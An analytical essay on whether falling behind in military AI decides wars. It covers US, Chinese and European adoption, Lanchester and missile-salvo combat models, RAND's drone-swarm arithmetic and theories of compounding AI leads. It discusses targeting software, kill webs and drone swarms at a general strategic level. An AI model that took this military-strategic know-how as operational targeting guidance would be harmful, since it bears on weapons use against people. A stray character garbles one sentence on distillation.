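# Military AI adoption in the United States, China and Europe, and whether falling behind decides conflicts

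## The claim that falling behind in military AI loses conflicts

Military AI is the use of machine-learning systems by armed forces, including image recognition in drones, software that proposes targets to officers, and language models that help staff draw up plans. The United States, China and European states are all adopting these systems, and officials in each have warned against falling behind a rival. These warnings affect what governments spend, what technology they let companies export, and how much risk they accept from systems that nobody has fully tested.

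The strongest form of the claim is that a lead in military AI compounds. A state with slightly better AI uses it to build the next generation of AI, so a rival that is a few months behind falls further behind. By the time the two fight, the gap is large enough to decide who holds a piece of ground or controls a computer network. Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, makes this argument in remarks quoted by Thiessen (2026) in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column. During the Cold War, Brose says, the United States could have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by building missiles faster. With AI, he thinks a country can lose "a lead that is never recoverable". Brose sells autonomous weapons, which is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it.

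Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", a line quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). His claim depends on AI progress first speeding up so sharply that a few months separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones, a condition that people who repeat the line tend to omit. In this argument, the leader ends up with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

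The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, has adopted a version of this claim that does not depend on self-improving machines. In this version, the advantage comes from fielding systems early, learning from their use and updating them faster than an enemy can adapt. Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders in the AI strategy he signed in January 2026 that "speed wins" and that they should manage adoption rates as "decisive variables".

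### Four links and three levels of outcome

Both versions of the claim depend on the same four steps. Better AI has to lead to faster adoption by the armed forces. Adoption has to improve results in individual fights, those results have to add up to gains in a campaign, and the campaign has to achieve the government's aims in going to war. Any one of these steps can fail even if the other three hold.

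For a small lead in military AI to decide a war, the links between AI performance and the political result must also amplify it. Suppose one side's AI is 20 per cent better by some measure, and the advantage passes through four links, from test scores to trained brigades, to destroyed targets, to territory, and then to the political result. If each link passes on half of the advantage it receives, a little over 1 per cent reaches the political result, which would be lost among the effects of weather, luck and generalship. If each link doubles the advantage, it grows sixteenfold. The numbers are invented and the unit changes at every link, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why evidence that AI helps is not yet evidence that a small lead decides wars.

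The first link depends on the distinction between capability and adoption, which talk of an "AI race" tends to blur. Capability is what a state's best available AI systems can do, while adoption is how far its forces have bought those systems, fielded them, trained with them and reorganised around them. The aircraft carrier is the standard example of a state developing a capability first but losing the lead in adoption. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 and first saw it as a way to provide spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a floating airfield that could strike on its own.

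Something similar could happen with AI. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks that a three-month gap between the two sides' best models can disappear quickly if the side with the weaker model is better at "turning AI into operational tempo". In his strategy, Hegseth had to order that new models reach the forces within 30 days of public release, which suggests that good models do not get there automatically. Any claim that a country leads therefore needs a stated measure, because a country can be months ahead in models but have fewer brigades that know how to use them.

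Outcomes also need to be defined, at three levels. An engagement is one fight, such as a drone against a vehicle or an intruder against a network's defenders. A campaign consists of many engagements and is measured by the ground, targets or access won. The political result is whether a side met its war aims.

A hypothetical country invades a smaller neighbour to replace its government. The invader's software finds the defenders' guns within minutes, and it wins nine out of ten artillery duels. It takes two border provinces but then stalls because it has too few infantry to hold the towns. The neighbour's cabinet moves to another city and refuses to sign any agreement. After three years, the invader's voters tire of the war and the troops go home. The invader would have seemed to be winning if judged by artillery duels or, for a while, by territory, but it never replaced the government.

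### What military AI does today

Finding targets is the oldest of the four main uses. Satellites, drones and radars produce far more images and signals than people can look through, and software can mark the likely launchers, ships or vehicles. Horowitz describes an early case, the Pentagon's Project Maven, which aimed to automate the analysis of drone video. Finding targets is part of the kill chain, the steps from locating a target to striking it and checking the result. At long range, the whole chain has to keep running while the weapon is in the air, because a missile fired at a warship a thousand miles away needs updates on the ship's position. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, explains how a "kill web" of linked satellites, aircraft and ships can supply those updates, and that AI matters there because the data would overwhelm people.

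In planning and command, decision support systems gather data and propose targets or plans for people to approve. The best known is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, which pools intelligence from many sources in one interface and now includes language models. Commanders hope it will save them time. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said that the ability to see, understand, decide and act faster than the enemy will determine who wins a modern conflict, according to GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*.

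Drones are the most familiar military use of AI, though pilots still steer most of them by radio. The usual form of autonomy is terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone through the last stretch to its target when jamming cuts the radio link. Scharre (2026), in *Losing the War of the Future*, puts that stretch at several hundred metres for many Ukrainian drones. Ukraine also builds long-range drones that fly up to 600 miles without satellite navigation by matching camera images to stored satellite images. Scharre expects swarms of thousands of drones that divide up work among themselves, but does not report any yet.

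In cyber operations, AI models look for software flaws, which defenders can patch or attackers can exploit, depending on who finds them first. According to officials quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the US National Security Agency relies on Mythos, a model made by Anthropic, to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems, and has tested whether the model could break into highly protected foreign networks.

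Some of these uses depend more than others on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. Terminal guidance has to run on a small computer inside a cheap aircraft, and last year's software may be good enough. Planning and cyber work depend much more on the newest models, so a lead of a few months, if it matters at all, should matter more there.

### Where the fear comes from

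American worry about a shrinking technological edge is older than the current AI boom. US planners relied on such an edge twice in the Cold War, first with nuclear weapons and then with stealth aircraft, precision weapons and satellite navigation. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned that the advantage was eroding and announced a programme to restore it through robotics, autonomous systems and big data, among other things. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) reports that he also conceded that his department did not dominate the technologies it hoped to exploit. The programme, which became known as the third offset, had a weakness from the start because it drew on technology from commercial companies, which is hard to keep from anyone else.

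In 2020 Xi Jinping summed up the modernisation of the Chinese military in three steps, which *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains. Mechanization gives the forces enough modern weapons. Informatization connects the weapons and collects their data. Intelligentization uses AI to manage that data, which has become too much for people to handle, and to speed up decisions. The National Defense University in Beijing made "intelligentized warfare" the leading idea of future conflict in its 2020 textbook on strategy (Mayer, 2025, *Codifying intelligentized warfare*). Chinese writers hope for more than parity. A professor at a Chinese military university, cited by Wang and colleagues, wrote of opening a new "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries.

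Europe first worried about falling behind in military AI, and later also about depending on foreign technology. A 2019 report by France's defence ministry, cited in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), argued that failing to integrate AI would mean losing operational advantage. NATO bought the Maven Smart System in March 2025, and Admiral Pierre Vandier, the alliance's commander for transformation, has said that Europe has no viable alternative to it (*Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*, The European Conservative). *Rebuilding deterrence* (2026), published by the EU's own security institute, EUISS, finds that European forces also still rely heavily on the United States for command and control and for intelligence.

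By 2026 Washington and Beijing were each alarmed by the other's progress in military AI, though they could not both be behind by the same measure. Liu (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that in April the Chinese military's newspaper urged faster integration of AI and pointed to the US-Israeli campaign as a sign that AI warfare had reached a "turning point". In December Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the US Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told a defence forum that China was building AI into its targeting networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined".

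### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

Brose claims without qualification that falling behind in military AI loses conflicts, and Aschenbrenner makes the same claim conditionally. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, comes close to it, expecting AI to reorder the factors that determine military power. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, denies that a lead in models can last, because rivals can train cheaper models on the outputs of stronger ones, a技 technique called distillation. A third group, including Horowitz and Scharre, holds that organisation matters more than technology, and that the advantage goes to the military that first learns to use a tool everyone can get.

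The disagreement depends largely on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to others. In 2018 Horowitz set out two scenarios. In the first, military AI stays close to commercial AI, so it spreads fast and being first brings little advantage. In the second, early adopters keep a larger advantage, either because the most important military uses come from secret defence research or because only the richest states can afford the computing power. Scharre thinks the first scenario has happened, but still wants the United States to extend its lead from about three months to 18. He thinks the extra time is useless unless the armed forces use it to reorganise.

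Another objection concerns the last step of the claim, from better technology to victory. Foreign Affairs' *How to Lose the Drone War* argues that American leaders need a theory of victory, an account of how drones would bring strategic success, before they buy them in quantity. The essay goes back to 1965, when President Johnson asked his defense secretary for a technological answer to dangerous reconnaissance missions in Vietnam. Reconnaissance improved, but the United States still lost the war.

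### Why the claim is hard to test

Few wars have involved much AI, and none has been fought between two large AI powers. The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) begins by acknowledging that researchers are at an early stage in understanding how AI affects warfighting. China's systems have not been used in combat, and Grantland and colleagues repeat a Brookings Institution judgement that outsiders cannot assess with high confidence how mature those systems are.

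Secrecy and the nature of software make it harder to compare countries' military AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so different governments are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Horowitz gives the example of the Reaper, an American armed drone with a remote pilot, which would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it.

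Isolating AI's effect is the harder problem, even where the facts are public. AI has reached the battlefield together with cheap drones, commercial satellites and new tactics. When a small drone with terminal guidance destroys a tank, the strike depends on a cheap airframe, a practised crew and whoever spotted the tank, as well as on the software. Armies that adopt AI well probably also tend to have good officers, money and helpful allies, which help win wars too. If both sides adopt the same tool within a few months, it may greatly change the fighting but have almost no effect on who wins.

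No single kind of evidence overcomes all these difficulties. Combat models, which are equations for how two forces wear each other down, can identify the conditions under which a small edge grows during a battle, but not whether real battles meet those conditions. Theories of arms races address the years before a war. They work out what follows if AI speeds up AI research, or if fear of falling behind tempts a state to strike first, and they are only as reliable as those premises. Statistics of past wars use real outcomes and can show how often the better-equipped side won, but almost none of those wars involved AI, and the better-equipped side was often richer as well.

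Records of adoption bear on the first link. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Such requests are good evidence of what an army wants, but they don't reliably show what its units have. Military journals have the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues warn that the articles they read may not reflect practice.

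Experiments can run the same task with and without AI, which is impossible in a war, so they are the best test of the second link, although their conditions are much tamer than combat. Recent wars let us observe all four links at once, but AI's effect is hard to separate from that of other factors. In cyber conflict, tests can measure fairly precisely whether a model breaks into a given network, but the network is often a mock-up that nobody is defending. Real operations face defenders, but the public learns about these operations late, from victims and governments that choose what to release.

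## Combat models: when a small advantage grows during a battle

In a combat model, an analyst assumes a difference between two forces and calculates what is left of each after a fight. Because the difference is assumed, these models can't test whether better AI makes a force fight better. There is also no accepted way to convert a three-month lag in AI into a percentage of fighting power. The models are useful for working out whether a force that is slightly better in each exchange of fire finishes the battle slightly ahead or far ahead.

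### Lanchester's two laws

The standard models go back to Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who set out during the First World War to describe fighting between aircraft. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the main result in a few lines. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of units on the two sides, which could be tanks, aircraft or soldiers. Each unit on the first side destroys $a$ enemy units per hour, and each unit on the second side destroys $b$. Everyone can see the enemy, and anyone who destroys a target moves on to another. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

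$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves $aA\,dA = bB\,dB$. Integrating both sides gives

$$aA^2 - bB^2 = \text{constant}$$

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so only $B$ can reach zero and the first side must win. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why the result is called the square law. Numbers count for more than effectiveness because an extra tank adds firepower and gives the enemy one more tank to destroy, while a better gun only adds firepower. In MacKay's example, a force with twice as many units beats one whose units are three times as effective, because two squared is four, which is more than three.

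The linear law applies when neither side can see individual targets and both fire into an area where they know the enemy to be, as artillery often does. A shell is then more likely to hit something if the area holds more enemies. Losses are proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bAB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aAB$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are rates per shooter and per target. The same division gives $aA - bB = \text{constant}$. Extra units still add fire, but they also make the force easier to hit, so fighting strength rises only in proportion to numbers. Lanchester reached the same law for hand-to-hand combat, in which men fight one opponent at a time and any extra men must wait.

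Suppose each side has 100 units and the first side's units are 10 per cent more effective, so that $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$. Under the square law the constant is $1.1 \times 100^2 - 100^2 = 1{,}000$. When the second side has no units left, $1.1A^2 = 1{,}000$, so the first side still has about 30. Under the linear law the constant is $110 - 100 = 10$, and the first side ends with about nine.

The square law therefore supports the fear of a small lag, because a small advantage grows during the battle. A 10 per cent edge leaves 30 survivors against none, and even a 1 per cent edge leaves about ten. Under the linear law, the side with a 10 per cent edge destroys 1.1 enemies for every unit it loses, and this ratio stays the same throughout the battle.

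But the square law also makes the edge easier to offset with numbers, because it raises the value of a small lead in numbers even more than that of a small lead in quality. The weaker side needs $\sqrt{1.1}$ times as many units, or about 105 against 100. An air force whose drones are 10 per cent worse because of their software could make up for it by building about 5 per cent more of them, whereas under the linear law it would need 10 per cent more.

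### Missile salvos and the threshold

Lanchester's equations describe a steady exchange of fire, but warships armed with missiles fight in bursts. Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, published a model of such fights in 1995. US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs it with Lanchester's laws as the mathematics behind the value of mass in battle. In the model, the second side's losses from one salvo are

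$$\Delta B = \frac{\alpha A - \delta B}{s}$$

where each attacking ship fires $\alpha$ accurate missiles, each defending ship can stop $\delta$ of them, and $s$ hits sink a ship. Losses can't fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present.

In a simple example, two fleets of ten ships fire at each other at the same moment. Each ship fires four accurate missiles and can stop three, and one hit sinks a ship. Each fleet stops 30 of the 40 missiles fired at it, and the remaining ten sink all its ships. If one fleet could stop 10 per cent more missiles, 33 instead of 30, only seven would get through, and it would keep three ships while the enemy lost all ten. The small improvement has a large effect because the outcome depends on the few missiles that get through, and three more interceptions remove 30 per cent of them.

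A small advantage grows this way only near the point where defence begins to fail. If each ship fired eight accurate missiles instead of four, the fleet would lose all ten ships with or without the better defence. If each fired three, nobody would lose a ship. With these numbers, the 10 per cent improvement changes the result only when the enemy fires between about 3 and 4.3 accurate missiles per ship. An enemy can also cancel the improvement by making its attack 10 per cent stronger. It would then fire 44 accurate missiles, and the 11 left after 33 interceptions would be enough to sink all ten ships.

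Firing first has a larger effect than any of this. If two fleets have identical weapons, but one finds the other and its 40 missiles arrive before the other launches, it sinks ten ships and loses none. This is the best mathematical support for Hegseth's slogan that "speed wins", since saving a few minutes in the kill chain could decide the battle. But the time saved has to be long enough, because a fleet that sees missiles coming can launch its own before they hit.

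### Quantity against quality

Burdette and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined four contests that recur in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. The cyber contest has little to do with attrition.

They use the square law to argue that AI favours the larger force. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts their main example, in which 300 superb autonomous fighters with a nine-to-one advantage in quality meet 950 cheaper ones. The better force has a strength of $9 \times 300^2 = 810{,}000$ and the larger one has $950^2 = 902{,}500$, so the larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left.

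In the square law, nine to one means that each fighter kills nine times as fast as each opponent. The outnumbered fighters destroy only about two aircraft for each one they lose. ScienceBlog instead describes the better fighter as able to kill nine enemies for each loss, which contradicts its report that the swarm wins "every time". At a constant nine for one, the 300 fighters would destroy all 950 opponents and lose about 106 of their own.

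The result also depends on the whole swarm being able to fight at once. MacKay shows that if a side splits its force into equal parts and the enemy fights them one after another, its fighting strength is divided by the number of parts. He also considers a small, superior force surrounded by a larger one that can't use all its numbers at once. The small force then has more targets than it needs, and each of its units faces roughly one effective attacker at a time. The table below applies these variations to the 300 and the 950. The last row returns to the square law once half of the 300 are lost, as MacKay recommends for the later stages of such a fight.

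| How the two forces meet | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, square law | The 950 | 304 |
| The 950 arrive in two equal waves, square law | The 300 | 200 |
| All at once, linear law | The 300 | 194 |
| The 950 get in each other's way (MacKay) | The 300 | 129 |

The cheaper force wins only in the first row, so RAND's conclusion depends on good coordination. A swarm of cheap aircraft would have to get that coordination from its software.

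The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945. According to ScienceBlog, RAND credits the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, with roughly that advantage in lethality over the propeller-driven American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled it. RAND suggests that this is probably about as large an edge as anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent, but one aircraft is weak evidence for such a general claim. The combat records are also hard to interpret. On 10 April 1945, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *April 10, 1945*, American bombers and their Mustang escorts shot down 30 of 50 Me 262s and lost ten bombers to the jets. This tally can't confirm a ratio between the jet and the Mustang because it mixes bombers with fighters.

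If tripling the force can offset a ninefold advantage, the few per cent that might separate two current targeting programs would hardly matter compared with the size of the two fleets. This would be true even if tripling the force could offset only a much smaller advantage.

### Precise mass and the cost of stopping it

A large air fleet used to be expensive because every aircraft needed a trained pilot. An autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie. Three of the robotic fighters would cost about 64 per cent as much as one J-20. Under the square law, a side that spent the same money on the cheaper aircraft could overcome a quality advantage of up to about 22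 to one (4.7 squared). Under the linear law, it could overcome an advantage of only 4.7 to one, so the more expensive aircraft would still be the better purchase if it were nine times as good.

Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for the wider trend towards large numbers of cheap weapons that are accurate enough to hit their targets. Armies have long had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, and guidance software makes that trade-off less severe. In the salvo model, better guidance raises the number of accurate missiles, and a lower price raises the number of launches. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, argue that expendable systems costing orders of magnitude less than today's platforms could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has larger forces. But such an enemy can also buy cheap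 drones, and the square law favours whichever side builds more.

Precise mass doesn't depend on frontier models. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine is fielding models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor. The paper also describes Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A ship that loses its radar can stop fewer missiles in the next salvo, so a modest image-recognition model could push a fleet over Hughes's threshold.

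A country can still fall badly behind in this kind of war. If one side's drones can finish an attack under jamming and the other side's can't, the gap is far larger than 10 per cent, and 5 per cent more drones won't close it. This gap arises because one side hasn't fielded a working system at all, so precise mass is a stronger reason to avoid adopting late than to avoid being a few months behind in capability.

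In the cost-exchange argument, the same reasoning applies to the defender. An opinion article in Aviation Week calls it unsustainable for a defender to stop a $20,000 drone with a $1 million missile, partly because the missile also takes longer to build. At those prices, the attacker can buy 50 drones for the cost of one missile. If the defender fires one missile at each drone, using up a stock of 100 missiles would cost the attacker $2 million and the defender $100 million.

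A defender who fires a missile that costs more than the drone it destroys is not necessarily losing. The missile was worth its price if the drone would have destroyed a $50 million radar, and a much richer country can afford a bad exchange for some time. Running out of missiles is the more serious problem because it can happen long before the money runs out. $\delta$ in Hughes's equation then falls to zero, and every accurate drone gets through. Cheap interceptors would remove much of the defender's disadvantage, and AI could also help by guiding them.

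### Hiding, finding and command

Which of Lanchester's laws applies depends partly on how well each side can hide and find targets. A force that can find individual targets uses aimed fire, and under the square law its strength grows with the square of its numbers. MacKay gives the example of tanks firing from dispersed, disguised positions at the edge of a wood. They can aim at the enemy, but the enemy can only fire back at the wood. AI that picks out tanks among trees would remove that protection, which would be a much bigger change than making each gun 10 per cent better.

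RAND expects forces that are hiding to keep up with those trying to find them. ScienceBlog describes RAND's proposal for "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. The software might also reveal some real forces to confuse the enemy further. Good deception has often depended on a few gifted people, as with the phantom armies before D-Day, and software could make it routine.

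RAND also has a mathematical argument that there are limits to finding the enemy. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, a class for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because delivery companies solve NP-hard routing problems well enough every day, and an army needs only a good enough picture of the battlefield. RAND's stronger point is that no computer can analyse information that its sensors never collected. Armies will have to find out by trying whether decoys will improve faster than sensors.

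RAND expects armies to keep their present mix of central and local command, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. It argues that AI adds thinking power, while the real constraint is information. A company commander and headquarters each know things the other doesn't; the commander, for example, knows more about the next village. This seems right wherever jamming cuts communications, but less certain where a network can immediately send headquarters everything the company sees.

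Lanchester's equations suggest why command software might still matter a great deal. Under the square law, if better coordination gets 105 units into a fight instead of 100, it adds about as much strength as making all 100 units 10 per cent more effective. A force that arrives together has twice the strength it would have if it arrived in two separate halves. But the gain depends on officers and units being able to use the software together, so a better model would add little in a headquarters that still takes a day to issue orders.

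### How the laws fit real battles

The 1945 battle of Iwo Jima is the classic success for the square law. J. H. Engel fitted the law to daily American troop numbers and published the result in 1954. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a recent study in which the square law accounts for 99 per cent of the variation, a logarithmic version, in which losses depend on a side's own numbers, for 94 per cent, and the linear law for 90 per cent. When three different laws all fit a decline in troop numbers this well, the fit is weak evidence for any one of them. Iwo Jima also matched Lanchester's assumptions unusually well, because the Japanese garrison could neither leave nor receive reinforcements, and nearly all of its men died.

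German losses in the Battle of Britain did not follow Lanchester's square law, although the battle should have suited it better because he had aircraft in mind. Johnson and MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted generalised versions of his equations to daily sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940. In their best fit, British losses rose with the number of German sorties to the power of 1.2, not far from the square law's power of one. German losses rose with German sorties to the power of 0.9 and did not depend on the number of British sorties, whereas under the square law doubling the British fighters would have doubled German losses.

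This bears on an old British argument about the "Big Wing", a plan to send fighters up in large formations instead of squadron by squadron. *To big wing, or not to big wing, now an answer* summarises Johnson and MacKay's conclusion that massed battles slightly favoured the Germans, so the plan appeared to be a mistake. The result is less firm than the exponents suggest. The equations fitted German losses less well than British ones, and generally fitted worse after 15 September, when losses per sortie fell sharply. Sorties are also a rough measure of the force in action, because many fighters never met the enemy. Even so, the square law failed for the defending side in the kind of combat it was invented for, and RAND's example of 300 against 950 aircraft depends on that law.

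Both laws fit the large land battles less well. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes used daily records from Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, and found that none of the basic laws fitted them adequately. According to *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, dividing the battle into phases and weighting different kinds of forces differently did not produce statistically significant results either. MacKay, who also cites Lucas and Turkes's work on the Ardennes, expects poor fits because people are unlikely to keep accurate daily records during the constant, tactically blind slaughter that Lanchester described, and good records are more likely to describe a string of small engagements.

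Jerome Bracken applied a more flexible model to the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. In his model, a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power $p$ and its own numbers raised to a power $q$, both estimated from the data. Fighting strength then equals effectiveness times numbers raised to the power $1 + p - q$. This exponent is two under the square law and one under the linear law. Other researchers who fitted the model to various battles found such different powers that MacKay considers it of little use for predicting any particular battle.

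Estimates of effectiveness also depend on which troops analysts count. MacKay, citing Bracken, reports that in the Ardennes the Allies had about eight support soldiers for every ten who fought, while the Germans had five. The two armies were about equally effective relative to their total numbers. Counting only the fighting troops would make the Allied soldier look more effective, although part of that advantage came from the support troops. Measuring AI's effect on a front-line unit raises the same problem if the unit also depends on a new staff of engineers and data analysts.

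The analyst Dean Hartley estimated $p = 0.45$ and $q = 0.75$ from a range of battles. A side's strength then depends on its numbers to the power of 0.7, so numbers matter less than under either of Lanchester's laws. With these values, the side with a 10 per cent edge would have only about three of its 100 units left after a fight to the finish, instead of 30. Its opponent would need about 15 per cent more units to cancel the edge. Applying the formula to RAND's fighters is questionable, but it implies that matching the 300 good ones would take about 6,900 cheap aircraft, rather than 900. If Hartley's average is roughly right, small advantages don't grow much during battles, and large numbers are a poorer substitute for quality than RAND's example suggests.

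Force ratios were also a poor guide to who won in a study by the Dupuy Institute (2018), an American organisation that studies historical combat data. The study compared two sets of engagements, one from the Second World War, and found the same result in both. Extra troops may still help, but their benefit may not show up in these counts, because commanders choose when to attack and a small force that accepts battle often has strong ground or surprise on its side. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces matters more than how many they have or how modern their weapons are.

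More complicated simulations can include terrain, supply and many types of weapons, but greater detail doesn't make them better tested. The Dupuy Institute says the whole field rests on a "base of sand" because analysts know so little about how combat works that they fill the gaps with expert judgement, and they have been reluctant to check the results against real battles. The same caution applies to newer work on AI. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports on a German research project that ran about 5,000 simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed maritime systems. In these simulations, how the systems' capabilities worked together mattered more than the number or quality of the platforms. The result fits the arithmetic of divided forces, but no navy has yet fought such a battle.

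### Retreat, replacements and adaptation

Armies seldom fight to the last unit, which limits how much a small advantage can grow. In the earlier example of 100 units a side, if the weaker side withdraws after losing 20, the better side has 82 left under both the square law and the linear law. The difference between 30 survivors under the square law and nine under the linear law comes from the end of the fight, which most battles never reach.

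If the same two forces meet again without replacements, the fight resumes where it stopped and the advantage keeps growing. If both sides first bring their forces back up to 100, the better side starts again with only its original edge. It saves about two units in each battle, and these savings add up but don't compound. The weaker side can cancel the advantage by sending 105 units to each new battle.

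Factories and recruitment therefore matter more in a long war than the basic equations allow for. A country could start with better software and still run out of aircraft to use it in. Peter Layton, of the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, discusses a war between the United States and China, citing a 2025 RAND study of the lessons China has drawn from Ukraine. In the scenario he describes, American industry can't replace combat losses quickly, and the US technological advantage shrinks as the war goes on.

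The equations don't include terrain, though a defender behind a river may hold off a stronger attacker. Lanchester's laws and Hughes's model describe engagements, so anyone who uses them to predict who will hold a province has to add assumptions about movement, supply and the willingness to keep fighting.

Armies also adapt between battles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine* cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy's finding that armies spread their soldiers further apart as weapons became more lethal. A Napoleonic regiment would have lasted minutes on a Second World War battlefield, but armies no longer fought in such tight formations by then. Dispersal and camouflage force an enemy to fire at areas instead of individual targets, which moves the battle from the square law towards the linear one and reduces the value of a small advantage.

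An enemy can also copy the source of the other side's advantage. Suppose the two forces of 100 fight ten battles, replacing their losses after each one, and the weaker side always withdraws after losing 20 units. If the weaker side catches up in software after the second battle, and both sides lose 20 units in each of the remaining eight, the early lead will have saved the better side about four of the 200 units it would otherwise have lost.

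## Theories of the race: whether an AI lead grows and whether fear of lagging causes war

A lead in software helps little in a long war if the enemy can copy it between battles. A country could lose a war because of a small lag only if its rival's lead lasts through the years before the fighting, and defeat is more likely if that lead grows. Fear of a lag is a separate danger, because a government that expects to fall behind may start a war even if the lag would have done it little harm.

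### When a lead grows

Suppose that two countries' AI doubles in performance every six months and that one country is seven months behind. At any time $t$, in months, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{2^{t/6}}{2^{(t-7)/6}} = 2^{7/6} \approx 2.2$$

Lanchester's equations depend on the ratio between the two sides' effectiveness, which does not change over time. After ten years of very fast progress, the follower is still seven months behind and the leader's AI is still 2.2 times as good. The absolute difference does grow, from 1.2 units when the follower has one unit to about 1,200 when it has 1,000, which may be why people take exponential progress as a sign that leads compound.

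The ratio grows if the leader improves at a faster rate than the follower, for example because it has extra resources. If more chips let the leader double every five months while the follower still needs six, the ratio rises from 2.2 to 3.9 in two years.

Progress in AI can also speed up further progress. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the skill of human researchers no longer limits the pace once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, and AI might also ease a shortage of computing power by designing better chips. If each doubling of capability then takes half as long as the one before (12 months, then six, then three), and the follower moves along the same path seven months later, the leader starts out 1.3 times as capable. The ratio grows to 1.6 after a year, 2.2 after 18 months and eight after 23 months, although the lag stays at seven months.

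This curve reaches infinity after 24 months, so something has to stop it, such as a lack of electricity or new ideas. If progress then levels off, the follower reaches the same level seven months later and the ratio falls back to one. The leader would have to use its great superiority in the short period before it ended. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect such a levelling off. They map how a country's AI depends on chips, electricity, water and skilled staff, each of which takes a different time to expand, and they think foreign supplies can postpone the limit. Their model has no numbers yet, so it can't show how far away the limit is.

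Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combines both routes to a growing lead. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he writes that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He calls this a possibility and thinks it depends mainly on whether export controls keep millions of chips from China. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* likewise describes computing power as the most important ingredient of frontier models and warns democracies against squandering their lead in it. Anthropic would benefit from rules that hold back Chinese competitors. In a pitch deck quoted in *The three main doctrines*, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. It is early to judge that forecast, but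 the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed since 2023.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the one the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates it was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. If AI makes military technology advance ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years in AI would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years.

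By the same arithmetic, a seven-month lead equals about six years of military technology. An army with equipment from 2020 would be at a real disadvantage against today's drones, but that gap is much smaller than the one in 1991. The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained its crews, whereas a superintelligent system would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to turn those designs into weapons quickly, so his argument depends on a forecast about industry as well as one about science.

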